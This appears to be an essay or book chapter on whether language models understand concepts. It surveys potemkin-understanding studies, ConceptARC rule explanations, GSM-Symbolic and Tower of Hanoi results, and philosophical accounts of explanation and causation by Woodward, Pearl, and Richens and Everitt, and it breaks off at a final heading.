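Mancoridis and colleagues began their search for potemkins with definitions, reasoning that someone who can clearly define a haiku understands what a haiku is. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they then gave it three kinds of task.

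- In classification, the model had to say whether something was an example of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme).
- In generation, it had to produce an example that met extra conditions. It might have to write an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity".
- In editing, it had to change something so that it became an example or stopped being one, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

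The paper reports failure rates of 0.55 for classification and 0.40 each for generation and editing. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin gets half of them wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to make 1 stand for pure guessing. The models got about 28 per cent of the classification questions wrong. The paper does not double the other two rates, so the models failed 40 per cent of the generation and editing tasks.

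Some of these failures may have little to do with the concept. In game theory, a model might have to invent a game in which one player's equilibrium strategy uses a particular probability and no two payoffs are equal. A student who understood equilibrium could still get the arithmetic wrong. Google's Gemini 2.0 and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 failed none of those on psychological biases. Whether a post shows a bias such as "catastrophizing" is partly a matter of opinion, and the correct answers for classifying biases came from majority votes of three psychologists on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

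A more serious objection is that people show the gap too. According to the paper, GPT-4o's combination of right and wrong answers about rhyme is "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". That doesn't seem true of concepts in general, since physics students can recite Newton's third law and still get the truck question wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one definition may be too weak a test. They tried a stricter standard, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone, but its later answers were only modestly better. They also show mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. But they never gave the tasks to people, so we don't know how large the human gap would be or whether the models' gap is larger.

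The kind of mistakes may matter more than how many there are. Over 40 per cent of Mazur's class shared one false belief about current, and a teacher who knows about it can test for it with a single question. But no false belief about rhyme explains why GPT-4o would choose a word and then say it doesn't rhyme.

To see how common such contradictions are, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own answers in fresh queries and asked whether each one was an example of the concept. The models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time overall. The rate was about 32 per cent for GPT-4o and about 2 per cent for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. (The paper doubles these rates as well.) Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models have conflicting notions of the same concept.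 This fits GPT-4o well, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1, which almost always agreed with itself, failed about half of the editing tasks. Perhaps it had stable misconceptions or trouble with the task format.

In a further test, each model that answered a benchmark question correctly wrote five new questions on the same concept and answered them. It also wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error in it, then graded both versions. The grades were wrong about 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound on misunderstanding, because it misses bad answers that the same model then accepts. But the figure would also include cases where a model failed to insert an error when asked, which doesn't necessarily mean it misunderstood the concept.

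### Newer models and other tests

Later studies have found similar gaps with different methods. *CORE* (2025) asked models that had got a mathematics exercise wrong to describe the concept behind it, such as linear independence. Most of the descriptions were accurate and thorough, so missing knowledge was not usually the problem. Because the test began with wrong answers, it does not show how often a model that can describe a concept will fail to use it. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) gave models definitions of the categories they had to sort text into. The definitions greatly improved the models' explanations but often did not make the sorting more accurate.

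The gap can be very large when models reason about what other people know. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise a character's state of mind with how well they use it to predict or judge what the character does. On a benchmark called SimpleToM, a Llama model recognised the state of mind 99.4 per cent of the time but got only 27.5 per cent of the applied questions right. The smallest gap for any model was 21 percentage points. The paper's interventions closed part of the gap, so it suggests that the models have some of the ability but don't use it unaided.

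Newer models do better when someone gives them the definition. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-6-astra and a DeepSeek model, partly on 1,244 questions that give a word a new meaning and then ask the model to use it. The two GPT models rarely had trouble applying a definition they were given. They had more trouble when a document used a term in a special sense and the definition was missing. For instance, a contract may define "Trademarks" in its own way, and a model that has not seen this definition may answer a question about the contract wrongly. These results are evidence against the idea that language models in general cannot use a definition, although the test differs from the potemkin test, in which the models supplied their own definitions.

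Broad general knowledge can also hide gaps in an explanation. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers altered definitions of technical terms and asked models whether they were correct. One definition should have said that a standby part takes over when a failure occurs "in a primary element". The altered version left out those four words, so it no longer specified where the failure had to occur. The models accepted it, seemingly because they filled in the missing part from what they already knew. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one of the other models rejected. A person who knows a subject well can make the same mistake when proofreading, so these errors may come from knowing too much rather than too little.

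### Rules behind right answers

So far the models have explained concepts in general, but we can learn more by asking a system to state the rule it is following in a particular case. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) does this with puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of the ARC benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet designed in 2019 to test abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has 480 of these puzzles, built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

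The models received the grids as rows of digits, each standing for a colour. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 73 per cent for people. On accuracy alone, o3 would seem to be at least as competent as people at this kind of reasoning.

But Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects, and one person wrote just that. The rule from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two. This happened to fit all the examples, but the numbers are arbitrary labels, and Gemini got the new grid wrong. In another puzzle, the solver must pick out the colour in the middle. The rule from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was to find the numbers that occurred least often and choose the second smallest, which happened to give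 the right answer. Beger and colleagues call such rules "correct-unintended", because they fit the examples but miss the concept the puzzle is about.

About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. The figure for o3 comes from runs in which it could write and run code, where it solved 75.6 per cent of the puzzles. In the runs without code, where it scored 77.1 per cent, the share was about 32 per cent. The table gives the results for all three models with code available. People saw the puzzles only as images.

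| | Right answers, text (%) | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule (%) | Right answers, images (%) | Intended rules, images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 27.2 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 18.6 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

The comparison with people has weaknesses. Nobody collected rules for the puzzles that people got wrong, and for about 19 per cent of correct human answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. In the worst case, where all of these were bad rules, the human share would rise from 7 to about 26 per cent, just below o3's, but the true difference between people and o3 is probably much larger. Labelling the rules also took some judgement, though four people who independently labelled the same 192 rules agreed about 85 per cent of the time on average.

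A more important difference is that people looked at coloured shapes while the models read digits. A person who had to read rows of digits might also start noticing patterns in the numbers, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing the claim, often made about ARC, that a high score on the digit version shows humanlike abstraction. Their evidence counts against that claim, but it gives less support to the idea that people would do better than models under the same conditions.

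With images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but they found the intended rule more often than the right answer. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5 per cent of the puzzles and solved only 5.8 per cent. The models often misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in about half of o3's solutions and three-quarters of Gemini's. Accuracy therefore understated the models' competence with images, though it had overstated their competence with digits.

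A correct rule with a wrong answer looks just like a potemkin, since the system can explain something but not do it. Here, though, the likely cause is poor visual perception rather than a failure to understand the rule. Some failures in the potemkin study, where a model had to meet several conditions at once, may also have a cause other than misunderstanding the concept. An examiner could check by removing difficulties unrelated to the concept, such as the extra conditions, and seeing whether the failures disappear.

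### What an explanation predicts

The seven models in the potemkin study defined almost everything correctly, so an examiner could learn very little from a correct definition about which tasks a model would fail. Asking physics students to state Newton's third law has the same problem, since they can all recite it. Teachers can instead ask students a few questions aimed at well-known misconceptions, but nobody has a comparable list for language models, whose mistakes may also change from one version to the next.

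A model's stated rule for a particular puzzle predicts more, though it predicts the answer given with it better than it predicts what the model will do on another attempt. In the runs with code, the models' grids matched their stated rules in over 90 per cent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, although this does not prove that the rules produced the grids. But when each model tried 48 puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55 per cent of the puzzles.

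Bad rules can be especially useful because they suggest where a system will go wrong. If Gemini sorts shapes by the number of their colour, renumbering the colours should change its answer, but would not affect a person who removes the top and bottom objects. Beger and colleagues tried something similar with a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the original ARC puzzles. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", leaving every shape and position unchanged. In two runs, accuracy fell from 77 and 81 per cent to 63 and 67 per cent. Some of this drop may have occurred because unfamiliar symbols are harder for the model to read, rather than because it was using shortcuts based on the numbers. The model still solved most of the puzzles, which it could not have done by relying on the numbers alone.

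## What would happen if conditions were different

Researchers replaced the digits in GPT-5.2's puzzles with symbols to find out what its answers depended on. The philosopher James Woodward thinks all explanation has this aim. On his account, explaining a fact means giving information that answers what-if questions about it.

Hempel, whose account was the leading one in the middle of the twentieth century, held that we explain a fact by deducing it from a law of nature and the circumstances, which shows that we should have expected it. Woodward, in *Explanation*, reviews the cases that caused trouble for this view. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. But we can just as well deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, and nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is that tall. Similarly, men who take birth control pills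 never get pregnant, so we can deduce that John Jones, who takes them, won't either, even though the pills have nothing to do with it.

These deductions are valid and their conclusions are true, but we can't rely on them to work out what would happen under other conditions. Jones would still not get pregnant if he stopped taking the pills, and lengthening the shadow with a lamp would not make the pole taller.

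### The charged wire

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, uses the example of a long, straight wire with electric charge spread evenly along it. Textbooks explain the strength of the field around the wire by dividing it into tiny segments, applying Coulomb's law to each one and adding up the results. This gives

*E* = *λ* / (2π*ε*<sub>0</sub>*r*),

where *E* is the strength of the field, *λ* the charge per metre, *r* the distance from the wire and *ε*<sub>0</sub> a constant. Hempel would have pointed out that this is a deduction from a law. Woodward is more interested in what else we can do with it. If someone doubled the charge, the field would double, and at twice the distance it would be half as strong. The same method also works if someone bends the wire into a circle or replaces it with a charged sphere. Outside a sphere, doubling the distance from the centre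 cuts the field to a quarter. The derivation also shows what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

According to Woodward, an explanation must answer a range of questions about what would happen if conditions were different. Information that answers them is enough for an explanation, even if it doesn't include a law of nature.

Some what-if questions are misleading. A barometer falls before a storm, so in one sense there would have been no storm if the barometer hadn't fallen. The barometer still doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Woodward therefore considers only changes made by an intervention, which sets a variable from outside, as an experimenter does, instead of just observing it. Turning the barometer's needle by hand is an intervention, and it would not bring on a storm.

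His exact conditions rule out other explanations for a change in the effect. Suppose we want to know whether water makes a plant grow taller. The intervention must be the only reason that the amount of water changes, it must affect the height only through the water, and it must not coincide with other causes of growth. A gardener breaks these conditions by damaging the stems with the hose or by watering only the plants in the sun. A natural process can also meet the conditions, without any human involvement.

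Woodward admits that this definition uses the idea of a cause, so it cannot explain what causes are in simpler terms, but it can still help us find them. For example, we can check whether the hose damages the stems before we know whether water makes plants grow.

An explanation must also rely on a generalisation that stays true under the intervention, a property Woodward calls invariance. All the coins in my pocket may be dimes, but putting another coin in won't turn it into a dime.

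### Why some explanations go deeper

Invariance comes in degrees, and Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use this to explain why some explanations are deeper than others. They begin with a plant whose height follows a simple formula:

height = *a*<sub>1</sub> × water + *a*<sub>2</sub> × fertiliser + other influences.

If a formula correctly predicts how much taller a plant would have been with an extra litre of water, it explains something about the plant's height. But the explanation is shallow, because the formula would be badly wrong if a gardener poured the whole season's water on the plant on the last day. A theory of how plants grow would still hold in that case and in many others.

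Galileo's law of free fall is deeper than the plant formula but still limited. Under this law, an object that takes *t* seconds to land has fallen 4.9*t*<sup>2</sup> metres. The law fails for very great heights and on Mars, where a fall that takes one second on Earth takes about 1.6 seconds. Newton's laws give the right answer in both cases because they include the planet's mass and radius. Galileo's law treats these as fixed background conditions, so it cannot be used to work out what would happen if they changed. Hitchcock and Woodward think that bringing such conditions into an explanation is perhaps the most basic way to deepen it.

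On this view, depth is a matter of how many other circumstances of the same object an explanation covers. Friedman and Kitcher would say instead that Newton's laws are better because they cover more kinds of things with fewer principles. Newton's laws do both, so they don't settle which of these matters. A doctored version of Galileo's law shows more clearly what Hitchcock and Woodward have in mind:

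*h* + (*h* − *h*<sub>0</sub>)(*h* − *h*<sub>1</sub>)…(*h* − *h*<sub>*n*</sub>) = 4.9*t*<sup>2</sup>.

At each of the chosen heights *h*<sub>0</sub> to *h*<sub>*n*</sub>, one of the brackets is zero, so the formula agrees with Galileo's. Between those heights it gives wrong answers. An examiner who tested only the chosen heights would find it 100 per cent accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward deny that the formula explains anything, because an explanation must also hold for values close to the actual one.

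They also point out that depth and accuracy can conflict. A rough formula fitted to one kind of plant may predict its height better than a general theory of plant growth does. The shallow formula could then score higher on a test that includes only familiar conditions.

Adding detail doesn't always make an explanation better. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, discusses a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and is now pecking at something scarlet. Saying that it pecked because the thing was scarlet wrongly suggests that it would have ignored crimson. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had tickled it or offered it food. We could then say that it pecked because it saw something red, was tickled, or was offered food. Laura Franklin-Hall objects that, on Woodward's account, this longer explanation is better because it covers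 more of the ways to get a peck. Blanchard replies that it poorly identifies what we could have changed to stop this pigeon from pecking, which was the colour.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave ideas like these a mathematical form. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) builds on his structural causal models. Such a model has an equation for each variable we want to study, showing how its value depends on other variables. Some of these are background variables, whose values come from outside the model with given probabilities. To represent an intervention on a variable, we replace its equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations unchanged.

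Pearl distinguishes three levels of question that we can ask about a model.

- Seeing: how likely is *Y* if we observe that *X* = 1? We write this as *P*(*Y* | *X* = 1).
- Doing: how likely is *Y* if we set *X* to 1? We write this as *P*(*Y* | do(*X* = 1)).
- Imagining: in a case where *X* was 1 and we know how *Y* turned out, how likely is it that *Y* would have been different if *X* had been 0?

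Bareinboim and colleagues invent a drug for which the answers differ sharply. It helps the quarter of patients who are naturally resistant to a disease and harms everyone else. Doctors give it mostly to people with high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant patients have. As a result, 74 per cent of the people who take the drug survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet only 25 per cent would survive if everyone took it, and 40 per cent would survive if no one did. About 2 per cent of the patients who died without taking the drug would have lived if they had taken it.

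An experiment would show that giving this drug to everyone is a bad idea. But experiments can't answer every question about imagined cases, as two models with fair coins show. Let *X* and *U* be independent, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. We can observe *X* and *Y* but not *U*.

- Model 1: *Y* = *U*.
- Model 2: *Y* = 1 exactly when *X* and *U* differ.

| *X* | *U* | *Y* in model 1 | *Y* in model 2 |
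|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely, and in both models each combination of *X* and *Y* occurs in exactly one row, so each combination has probability one quarter. Observing *X* and *Y* therefore can't distinguish the models, no matter how much data we collect.

Experiments on *X* don't distinguish the two models either. If we set *X* to 0, *Y* equals *U* in both models. If we set *X* to 1, *Y* equals *U* in model 1 and the opposite of *U* in model 2. Because *U* is a fair coin, *Y* is 1 with probability 1/2 in every case.

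Suppose that *X* = 1 and *Y* = 1 in a single case, and we want to know what *Y* would have been if *X* had been 0. We work out what *U* must have been, keep it fixed, change *X* to 0 and calculate *Y* again. In model 1, *Y* = 1 means that *U* was 1, so *Y* would still have been 1. In model 2, *Y* = 1 means that *X* and *U* differed, so *U* was 0. If *X* had also been 0, the two would have been the same, and *Y* would have been 0.

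If *X* is a treatment and *Y* is recovery, the treatment makes no difference to anybody in model 1. In model 2 it makes a difference to everybody, since half the patients recover only with it and the other half only without it. These effects cancel out in the averages. Two doctors who believed different models would agree about the results of every trial and still disagree about whether the treatment cured a particular patient. They could settle this if they found a way to measure *U*, but repeating the trial with more patients would not help.

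Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that the levels stay separate in almost every causal model. A level collapses into a lower one for a given model if every model that gives the same answers at the lower level also gives the same answers at the higher one. The models for which any such collapse occurs have measure zero, so the probability of picking one at random from any smooth distribution is 0.

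Like the coin example, the proof works by constructing rival models. From any model, we can construct another that fits the same observations but gives different results for some intervention. One way is to replace the causal links between the variables with a hidden common cause. It is harder to construct a rival that matches the original in every experiment but differs on what would have happened to the same individual under two different treatments. This requires small changes to the hidden conditions that cancel out in every experiment.

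So right answers at one level generally don't settle the questions at the next. Scientists can sometimes learn about causes from observation, but the theorem shows that they need knowledge beyond the observed data. They often know something about which variables can affect which, and Pearl's methods show when this knowledge and the data are enough to predict the effect of an intervention. A language model may get such knowledge from its training text, which contains reports of experiments and people's explanations as well as observations. It could then correctly answer a question about doing or imagining by repeating what it has read.

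### Agents that must have learned the causes

Another theorem seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to achieve something. The theorem is stronger than an earlier result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed in 1970 that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Their proof established much less, because a controller that always does the same thing could count as a model.

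They measure performance by regret, the difference between the average payoff of the best possible decisions and the payoff of the agent's decisions. The theorem depends on several assumptions.

- The agent makes a decision that doesn't affect its environment. For example, it may diagnose a patient but not treat one.
- No single decision is best in every possible environment.
- The agent has low regret after any change that sets or alters a variable without regard to the others, and after any random mixture of such changes. Someone tells the agent which change has occurred.
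- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one in which a variable affects how much the payoff varies but never its average.

The storm example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether there will be a storm, and low pressure brings a storm 80 per cent of the time. We tell the agent that somebody has lowered the pressure, and it predicts a storm. We then tell it that with probability *q* somebody has only lowered the pressure, and that otherwise they have also prevented any storm. The chance of a storm is now 0.8*q*. A good agent predicts a storm when this is above 0.5, so it changes its prediction when *q* falls below 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

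Someone who knows nothing about the weather can run this calculation backwards. By trying different values of *q*, they find that the agent switches at 0.625 and conclude that low pressure brings a storm with probability 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. They can find the probability for normal pressure in a similar way. If the two probabilities differ, pressure affects storms. They can also ask about setting the barometer's needle to different positions, and will find that this doesn't change the chance of a storm.

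In the general proof, Richens and Everitt start with the variables that directly affect the payoff, then work back through their causes. If the agent always makes the best possible decisions, this method recovers the exact causal model of everything that influences the payoff. If its decisions fall slightly short of the best (a small "regret"), the errors in the recovered model are roughly proportional to the regret, and some weak causal links may be missing. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good decisions.

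Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To assess the patients' risks without first experimenting on them, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean learning a causal model.

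This is a weaker sense of "understanding" than the everyday one. The theorem shows that someone could work out the causal model from the agent's decisions, but not that the agent could state the model or uses anything like it when deciding. A machine like Block's, with a stored decision for every possible change, would also satisfy the theorem.

The result is also consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The agent's decisions under many interventions already provide information about doing, and Richens and Everitt use them to work out the effects of all other interventions. Their result does not extend to imagining. In the coin example, an agent could make the best possible decisions after every intervention on *X* and *Y*, and those decisions would be the same whichever model was true.

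The assumption about the range of changes is the hardest to meet. No evaluation can try every intervention on every variable, so a good score on a few changed test questions doesn't prove that a system has learned the causes. But the theorem implies that a system whose decisions don't reflect the causal structure will fall short of the best possible performance after at least one change. Examiners therefore have a reason to look for that change, although the theorem doesn't identify it.

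### Later versions of the theorem

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) relax some of the theorem's assumptions in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extending it to agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a robot in a factory.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must learn in order to pursue many goals in an environment that stays the same. They show that its decisions reveal how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. The method again relies on finding where the agent switches. They give it a choice between two plans, such as making something happen at most *k* times in *n* attempts or more than *k* times, and vary *k*. If *P* is the true probability of moving from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most

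√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))),

where *n* is the largest number of successive subgoals in the agent's goals and *δ* measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. Suppose that *P* is one half and the agent always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best rate, so *δ* is 0.1. With 51 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.11, and with 501 it is at most about 0.03. But an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned any of these probabilities, even if its decisions are perfect.

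In a small simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also show that coping with a new environment requires more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. If two variables change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which affects the other, but it needs to know once somebody intervenes on one of them.

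*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average, and allows it to choose at random. It also shows that an agent that sees only part of its environment must keep track of whatever it needs to predict the outcomes it will face. But even perfect knowledge of what each action would lead to isn't generally enough to determine what a different action would have led to on a particular occasion, unless nothing in the environment happens by chance.

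### Explanations without causes

A teacher cannot share 20 pencils equally among three pupils because 3 does not divide 20. Part of this explanation fits Woodward's account, since adding a pencil would make equal shares possible. But nobody can intervene to make 3 divide 20. Woodward allows interventions that are physically impossible, but changing arithmetic is logically impossible. His 1997 paper assumes that all explanation is causal in a broad sense, though he notes in *Explanation* that philosophers dispute this.

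We could keep the what-if questions and drop the interventions. Cara's proof, for instance, lets us answer what-if questions about other divisors and bases. But we used interventions to rule out explaining the storm by the barometer and the flagpole's height by its shadow. Without them, we need another way to tell which fact explains which. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digit sum is, so either fact can be deduced from the other. We can't appeal to causes to say why the remainders in Cara's proof explain this and the bare rule doesn't.

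Woodward's account also has trouble with single events that have a backup cause. For example, Anne shot and killed Carl, but Bob was ready to shoot him if she didn't. Carl would have died without Anne's shot, so his death doesn't seem to depend on it. One reply is that the death does depend on Anne's shot if we also intervene to stop Bob. Woodward (1997) avoids the problem by considering only explanations of general patterns.

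### Does answering what-if questions amount to understanding?

Woodward's claim is about what an explanation must contain, which leaves open whether someone who can answer what-if questions thereby understands. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, comes close to saying that they do. He argues that we look for explanations when we think things could have been otherwise, and that we understand once we grasp what the difference depends on. Grasping this, like grasping his map of causes, means being able to anticipate the effects of a change.

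But a person can get the answers without grasping the connection. A student with a spreadsheet that contains an excellent theory of plant growth could type in whatever conditions the examiner asks about and read off the height. The student would answer every what-if question correctly without any idea why plants need water. Grimm could reply that the student isn't anticipating anything, because the spreadsheet makes the predictions. That seems right, but it means that the answers alone don't show whether the student understands. Richens and colleagues similarly say their theorem shows that a world model is present in an agent's decisions, but not how the agent uses it or what the agent knows.

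A wrong answer doesn't prove a lack of understanding either. Someone who understands how plants grow may make an arithmetic mistake, and a model that misreads a grid may still have found the right rule. Being able to answer every what-if question also shows little understanding if the answers are false. Grimm notes that astrologers, too, think they "see" how things depend on one another, and he attributes their mistakes to false background beliefs.

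Answering what-if questions should therefore be treated as evidence of understanding, not as all there is to it. The evidence is strongest when different explanations of a system's success would lead to different answers. For example, asking a student for the field at another distance from the wire wouldn't show whether they understand the derivation or have memorised the formula. Asking how the field changes if the wire is bent into a circle might show this, if they haven't memorised that formula too.

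## Testing systems with changed versions of the same problem

Researchers testing language models can seldom rule out memorisation, since the training data may include almost any question and its answer. One way to test for memorisation is to take a problem the model can solve, change one thing about it, and see whether the model's answer changes as it should.

### Changes that matter and changes that don't

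Some changes to a problem should not affect the answer. 471 is divisible by 3 whether the examiner writes it in figures, writes it in words, or asks about sharing 471 apples equally among three people. Other changes should produce a different answer. 472 is not a multiple of 3, and neither is 471 in base 8, where it stands for 313, although its digits still add up to 12.

A system that changes its answer when only the wording is different must be relying on something irrelevant, as Hans relied on the questioner's head movements. A system that keeps its answer when the base changes is ignoring something relevant, as Ben would be if he kept adding up digits in base 8. An examiner needs to try both kinds of change, because a machine that always says "no" will pass every test in which the answer should stay the same, and one that reverses its answer after any change will pass every test in which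 the answer should change.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys studies in which language models changed their answers because of the order of the information, the phrasing of the question or an irrelevant remark. Models have also kept an answer after a change to the problem made it wrong. In a classic psychological test, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the question is what somebody who can't see inside will think it contains. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate". According to Song and colleagues, later models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini can solve many of the standard tests, but small alterations can still make them fail.

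### Altered rules and irrelevant facts

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tried this on a larger scale in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They chose 11 tasks that GPT-4 and other models could do and changed a rule in each. For instance, the models had to add in base nine, or judge chess openings in which knights and bishops had swapped places. In base ten, 25 + 47 is 72. In base nine it is 73, because we carry at nine instead of ten. The models usually did better than guessing on the changed tasks, but consistently worse than on the familiar ones. Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions to check whether a model had understood the new rule, so that they could distinguish misunderstanding the rule from failing to apply it.

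These results fit neither pure memorisation, which would leave a model unable to add in base nine, nor a fully general grasp of addition. But people who have only added in base ten would also make more mistakes in base nine, at least when hurried, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect lack of practice.

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple turned 100 primary-school word problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. These changes should not matter, but models' accuracy varied from one version to the next and tended to fall when the numbers changed. It fell much further, by up to 65 per cent, when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't. In a problem about counting kiwis, they mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. School problems rarely contain numbers that the solver doesn't need, so using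 every number is a shortcut that normally works.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple, kept the rules the same and made the puzzles bigger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way. Only one disc may be moved at a time, and a larger disc may never go on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. But one short procedure works for any number of discs, so somebody who knows it has nothing new to discover when the stack grows.

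The reasoning models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved small puzzles but failed completely at large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was nearly perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves, and models began to fail at around eight, which take 255. Near the size at which they failed, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability.

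Opus and Lawsen (2025) soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. They object that the longest solutions didn't fit into the space the models had, and that the scoring treated a model that ran out of space like one that couldn't solve the puzzle. They also point out that some of the puzzles were impossible. In one, pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions, which can't be done with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The first author, Opus, was the AI Claude Opus. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Alex Lawsen later said that the reply was a joke and contained many mistakes.

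The objection about the boat is right, whoever made it, and the results for those crossings should be thrown out. The objection about space is weaker. If a move takes about ten tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the 255 moves needed for eight discs take about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write up to 64,000. Lack of space could explain failures with 15 discs, but it could hardly explain failures with eight.

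A better objection is that small error rates compound over long tasks. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, note that if each move is right with probability *p*, the chance of getting *L* moves right in a row is about *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. A solver that knows the procedure perfectly but slips once in a thousand moves would perform as follows.

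| Discs | Moves | Chance of no mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97 |
| 8 | 255 | 77 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2 |

This solver's accuracy collapses even though its grasp of the puzzle stays the same. This also explains why the procedure didn't help, since giving a model a procedure it can already work out adds nothing. Utsho and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle and again found sharp drops. They expected true reasoning to decline gradually, so they took an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching. But their own formula predicts a fairly abrupt drop from small, steady errors.

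A steady rate of slips can't explain all of the Apple results. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve. It also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves, and usually went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the internet contains few worked examples of the larger crossings. If so, at least for river crossings, the models had learned something closer to a stock of familiar solutions than to a way of solving such puzzles.

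Another complaint is that writing out thousands of moves is a strange way to show that you understand a puzzle. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan and others have pointed out that a model can write a program to solve it instead. A few lines of code can print the moves for any number of discs, and most people would consider that better evidence of understanding than a correct list of 4,095 moves.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck calls the Apple results "wrong". He blames a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem. GPT-5 Pro came before GPT-5.5, so the findings of Utsho and colleagues don't contradict him. But Bubeck works for the company that makes these models, and he gave no test results to support his claim. Subbarao Kambhampati, who is sceptical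 about how these models reason, told the magazine that the Apple team had found the limit of how many steps a model can follow. Newer models seem to have raised that limit, though unevenly, according to the magazine.

Recent successes strongly suggest that current models can sustain a long argument. In May 2026, for example, a reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. But finding a new proof is a different achievement from carrying out a known procedure without mistakes. Tal Linzen, whose laboratory had results similar to Apple's, says that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning.

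### Ten inputs for every rule

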